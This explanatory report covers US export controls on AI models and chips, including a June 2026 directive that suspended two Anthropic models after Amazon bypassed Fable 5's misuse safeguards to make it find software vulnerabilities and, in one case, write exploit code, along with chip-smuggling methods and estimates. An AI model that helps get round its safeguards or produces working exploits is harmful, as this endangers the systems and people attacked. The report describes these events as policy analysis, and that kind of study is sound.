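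On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule remained in the regulations. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS later issued guidance that the announcement had not relaxed the licence requirements for chips going to China or to companies headquartered there.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce had to send to Congress, as Pillsbury reported. In May 2026, GAO held in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce was such a rule, because it suspended obligations for everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a rule to both houses before the rule can take effect. GAO also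 held that the planned repeal was not yet a final action. Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun the repeal process, and one version of its press release used "initiated" where another used "announced".

BIS completed the repeal on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirmed that the rule removed ECCN 4E091. The control list no longer has an entry written for model weights.

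### The June 2026 directive

While the weights entry was still in the regulations but unenforced, Commerce restricted something the entry did not cover. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

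At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

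Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public notice. BIS has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

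The letter gave no detailed reason. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit the vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis by a law professor (Rozenshtein, 2026), reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

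Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a process set out in law. The company added that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new.

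On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and quicker reports of serious bypasses.

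During its two-week review of Amazon's report with the government, Anthropic also tested other models on the same material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government has not published contrary evidence. The result suggests that the reported bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere, though it doesn't show that Fable's safeguards would have held against a better attack.

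Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected retaliation. The government's willingness to lift the controls after a technical fix fits a security motive better, though it could have had both motives.

### Whether using a model is an export

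Rozenshtein distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its answers, and on any use of it. The weights are the easiest case, because if they are controlled, a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with them probably receives controlled technology. But that restriction would not apply to customers, and it could exclude researchers needed to repair a safeguard.

Some answers could also count as technology, because the EAR cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The US control list has covered technology for developing intrusion software since 2022, so instructions for a working attack might qualify. This argument supports restricting those answers, but to justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could. The letter did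 not specify which controlled items the models would help anyone develop.

The claim that any use of the model exports the model itself is much weaker. A deemed export requires a release, and BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release. A customer sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. Commerce could reply that customers can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, since sending them object code is an ordinary export, though an AI company doesn't send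 them the model in any form.

Anthropic could not easily have relied on the EAR's exemption for published software, though the essay calls that option plausible. If answering questions does not release the model, it probably does not publish the model either.

The two powers cited in the letter do not fill this gap, because both concern exports. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support for such a risk, but a customer in Canada is not in a listed country. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. The bill suggests that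 its supporters thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes legislates to settle a doubt.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive overturned. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which ended the immediate harm to the company. The legal theory behind the directive remains doubtful, and it would reach far beyond AI, because almost any online software service has foreign users. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could act more narrowly by publishing a temporary entry on the control list describing the capabilities that worry it, so that every developer would know the limit. The November rule on rented chips avoids much of the difficulty by attaching the licence requirement to the hardware.

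### Open-weight alternatives

Even a lawful control on closed models may send their users to open-weight ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of leading AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says such controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. A foreign user who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have done that particular task with a model that Commerce could not restrict.

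It is less clear how many users switched. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe, wrote that the order had hurt people defending computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. In another piece, it said the order had raised justified doubts about American companies as suppliers. These are reasonable predictions, but neither piece gives figures on customers who left, and 18 days is a short time for a business to replace its software. A company that has seen an American model become unavailable overnight might still keep an open-weight one in reserve, because no government can switch off a copy on the company's own machines.

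The objection is weaker for abilities that only one model has than for ordinary work, where many models are good enough. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, so a hostile intelligence service that was refused access would have had no equal substitute. A delay of some months could be valuable if defenders used it to repair the flaws Mythos found. The June order at first hindered those repairs because it also cut off the defenders' access.

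The Stanford study of supercomputers assessed what a determined buyer could already get elsewhere, and the same test suits models. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed scoring each bypass partly by how far it takes a user beyond widely available tools. The AI Diffusion Rule applied a version of the test when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. As open-weight models improve, fewer closed models are ahead of them, and a control on any one closed model is useful for less time.

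A developer can also escape controls on closed weights by publishing them, which removes the safeguards that officials cared about in June. Anthropic could disable Fable within hours and later add a filter because every user depended on its servers. Moonshot cannot disable or filter copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

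## Who ends up using the chips: smuggling, subsidiaries and rented computing

Officials lose track of many chips after the first sale, even though a chip, unlike a published model, can be in only one place at a time. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build Nvidia's chips into machines, often eight to a machine, and sell them to cloud providers, distributors and ordinary businesses, any of which can resell them. Licensing decisions depend on the customer and destination the seller declares, so a buyer in China may only need a company in a country with looser rules to place the order.

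The chips are then sold openly. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, reports that selling them is legal inside China and that The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors there in 2024. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes middlemen who match buyers with sellers, and repair shops that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned products.

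BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 to police trade in AI chips and every other dual-use item. For years it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts the agency's small budget with four federal cases since 2025, in which shell companies used false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

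### The prosecutions

The largest case concerns Supermicro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to violate export-control law, smuggling, and conspiring to defraud the United States. They did not charge Supermicro itself. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and that brokers sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI noted that the indictment gives a definite value for only some of the servers sent to China, the $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly used dummy servers to deceive inspectors, a method that BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) also describes. In July, *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the case had also implicated Nvidia's own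 staff.

In October 2025, Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in a Texas case to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using shipping documents that misdescribed the goods. According to Epoch AI, the plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. At about $25,000 each, those chips would have cost $44 million, so the value named in a case can be far higher than the value of the chips delivered.

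Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally. One of their companies, Janford Realtor, had never sold any property despite its name. According to the indictment, 400 A100s reached China, and investigators stopped two later shipments of newer chips.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use equipment worth about $390 million. Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, but deceiving a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods are.

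### How many chips have reached China

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling had probably undermined American controls significantly. It estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. It reached this figure by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Press investigations gave a fair idea of the number of sellers, but each could have sold anywhere from a few hundred to 12,000 chips a year.

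Epoch AI used a version of this method alongside a second one, in which it listed the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news stories, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. It expressed the results in H100-equivalents, which count a faster chip as several H100s. The count of sellers gave about 700,000 and the list of cases about 530,000. The combined estimate was 660,000 through the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total AI computing power.

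The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's list adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Before any discount for doubtful cases, the total would be about 350,000 if the list covered 80% of smuggling, and 2.8 million if it covered 10%. Epoch AI considered detection rates across that range and took 25% as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed account for about 90% of the list, so the findings in two investigations could change it a great deal.

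The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) reported on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The firm tracks chips from the factory and compares shipments with the data centres it can find elsewhere. It published no range, and only subscribers can see the full model.

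Three weeks later, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) set out some public evidence in *No Red Flags*. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Most of that gap could reflect bookkeeping, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. When a Taiwanese server is sold through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan doesn't count it as an export to China. Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of a machine full of advanced AI chips and far more than an ordinary server costs. SemiAnalysis put this trade at about $11 billion in 2026.

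Epoch AI found a smaller gap in earlier data. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may have held chips that were legal to sell to China at the time, such as the H20.

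| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None published |

The three figures are in different units. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts and the newer B200 about 1.8, so 1.5 gigawatts more likely means 800,000 to 1.2 million chips. Since a B200 does the work of more than two H100s, the total could be nearly 2 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of 2026, when expensive servers became much more common in the trade. The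 estimates may therefore differ less than they appear to, but only Epoch AI and CNAS explain their assumptions well enough for others to check them.

Megaspeed shows how suspected smuggling and lawful business can overlap. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The renting was generally lawful. But Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it counted those at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is the basis for suspecting diversion, though it does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department.

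### Subsidiaries and renting

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary, just as it does to supply the parent. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters asked whether it had suspended this older requirement too.

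BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies had stayed in force because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS also said that "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS had not defined the term. The guidance settled what exporters had to do next, but companies still did not know how long they could keep running chips bought during the confusion.

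A Chinese company could avoid the problem by renting computing power. If a Singaporean company owned the servers, the exporter was not selling to a Chinese firm. BIS's cloud opinions of 2009 and 2014 left rented computing power outside the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Better customs enforcement would not reduce the rented part. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* names renting and smuggling as the main reasons nobody can give a precise total.

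### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The agency's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

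12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips, well above this. But DeepSeek's V3 took only about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 760 H800s, the same run would take about five months instead of two. The limit can slow a company repeating a run of that size, but would not stop it.

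Morrison Foerster explained that data centres sharing work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers also needs a licence, even if it had no plans to do so when it bought the chips. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. American companies are exempt, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor needs, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. The limit on renting to Chinese companies applies to both companies. BIS can investigate and penalise an American owner more easily, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage.

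Shipments already on their way have until 21 December 2026 to arrive. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Companies can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster said some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals were contestable, which is understandable given the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

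Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule as the end of a loophole that China had used for years. But a Chinese company can still use chips in a data centre inside the United States, as Nanos and colleagues noted, because those chips are never exported.

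### Recommendations on the same chips

The limit on renting exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a customer, because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that they do not threaten national security in the way advanced AI models do. Anyone applying the exemption has to distinguish civilian uses from those that raise security concerns, even though both can run on identical hardware.

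A cloud operator can fairly easily recognise what an honest customer is doing. Training a language model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them. A recommender system does more looking up of user and product records, and it has to answer each request in a fraction of a second. Newer recommenders are harder to tell apart from language models because they use the same kind of neural network and also need large training runs. When a customer rents whole machines and installs its own software, the operator sees little more than electricity use and network traffic. The customer could also serve shoppers during the day and train a language model at night.

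ByteDance is the hardest case because it develops language models and also runs some of the world's largest recommender systems. An operator could give it a separate cluster for recommendations, with slow links to other machines, and keep logs of the software it runs. ByteDance would then have to show the operator some of its most valuable code. Without such evidence, the exemption depends mainly on the customer's word and on the operator's willingness to question a large customer. BIS's judgement that recommenders are harmless is also disputable. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, partly because members feared that China could manipulate what the app showed people.

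### Checking where chips are and who uses them

The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. A House committee sent it to the full House on 26 March 2026. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. Southern China is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler could not shorten that delay, but one who extracted the key could send the signed reply from a computer in Malaysia.

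This kind of check would expose a dummy server, which has no key to sign with. It would need some trusted servers in each region and new software on the chips, which would cost little compared with the AI servers being checked. But it can't identify the user, so a chip that stays in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were using it.

Nvidia built optional location software in 2025 but opposes compulsory kill switches and back doors, which it says hackers could exploit. Its chief executive said that year that he had seen no evidence of chips being diverted, but the guilty pleas in Texas have since made that claim untenable. The security objection is much stronger against a switch that can disable a chip than against a signed reply. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about back doors, and other foreign buyers may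 also dislike hardware that reports to the US government.

Customer screening checks who will use the chips. Under the January 2026 policy for H200 sales, an applicant must list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are based there, according to the Federal Register (2026). The November rule also makes data centres investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. These checks can find a Chinese parent in a company register, but they are much weaker against a shell company with a local director. Cloud companies also have to pay for the investigations, and they lose money whenever they turn a customer away.

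An inspection can confirm that the machines described in paperwork are in the building, but only on the day of the visit. Its value also depends on what the inspector is looking for. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to visit the site, but they went to check that the equipment was properly installed. More BIS inspectors could help, but they generally need the host government's consent.

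Congress could also give BIS better information. CNAS drafted a requirement for companies to notify the government about AI chip exports, which would give investigators a record to compare with what they find. A 2025 Senate bill would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines, which could be cheaper than searching thousands of resellers for the few that cheat. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not yet passed, could let BIS control remote use of chips that never leave the United States.

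All these measures work better with help from the countries where the chips are. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, but it was still on the list of five in November 2026. Under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. Their governments may cooperate to avoid those penalties, but they also want the data centres, and much of the demand for them comes from China.
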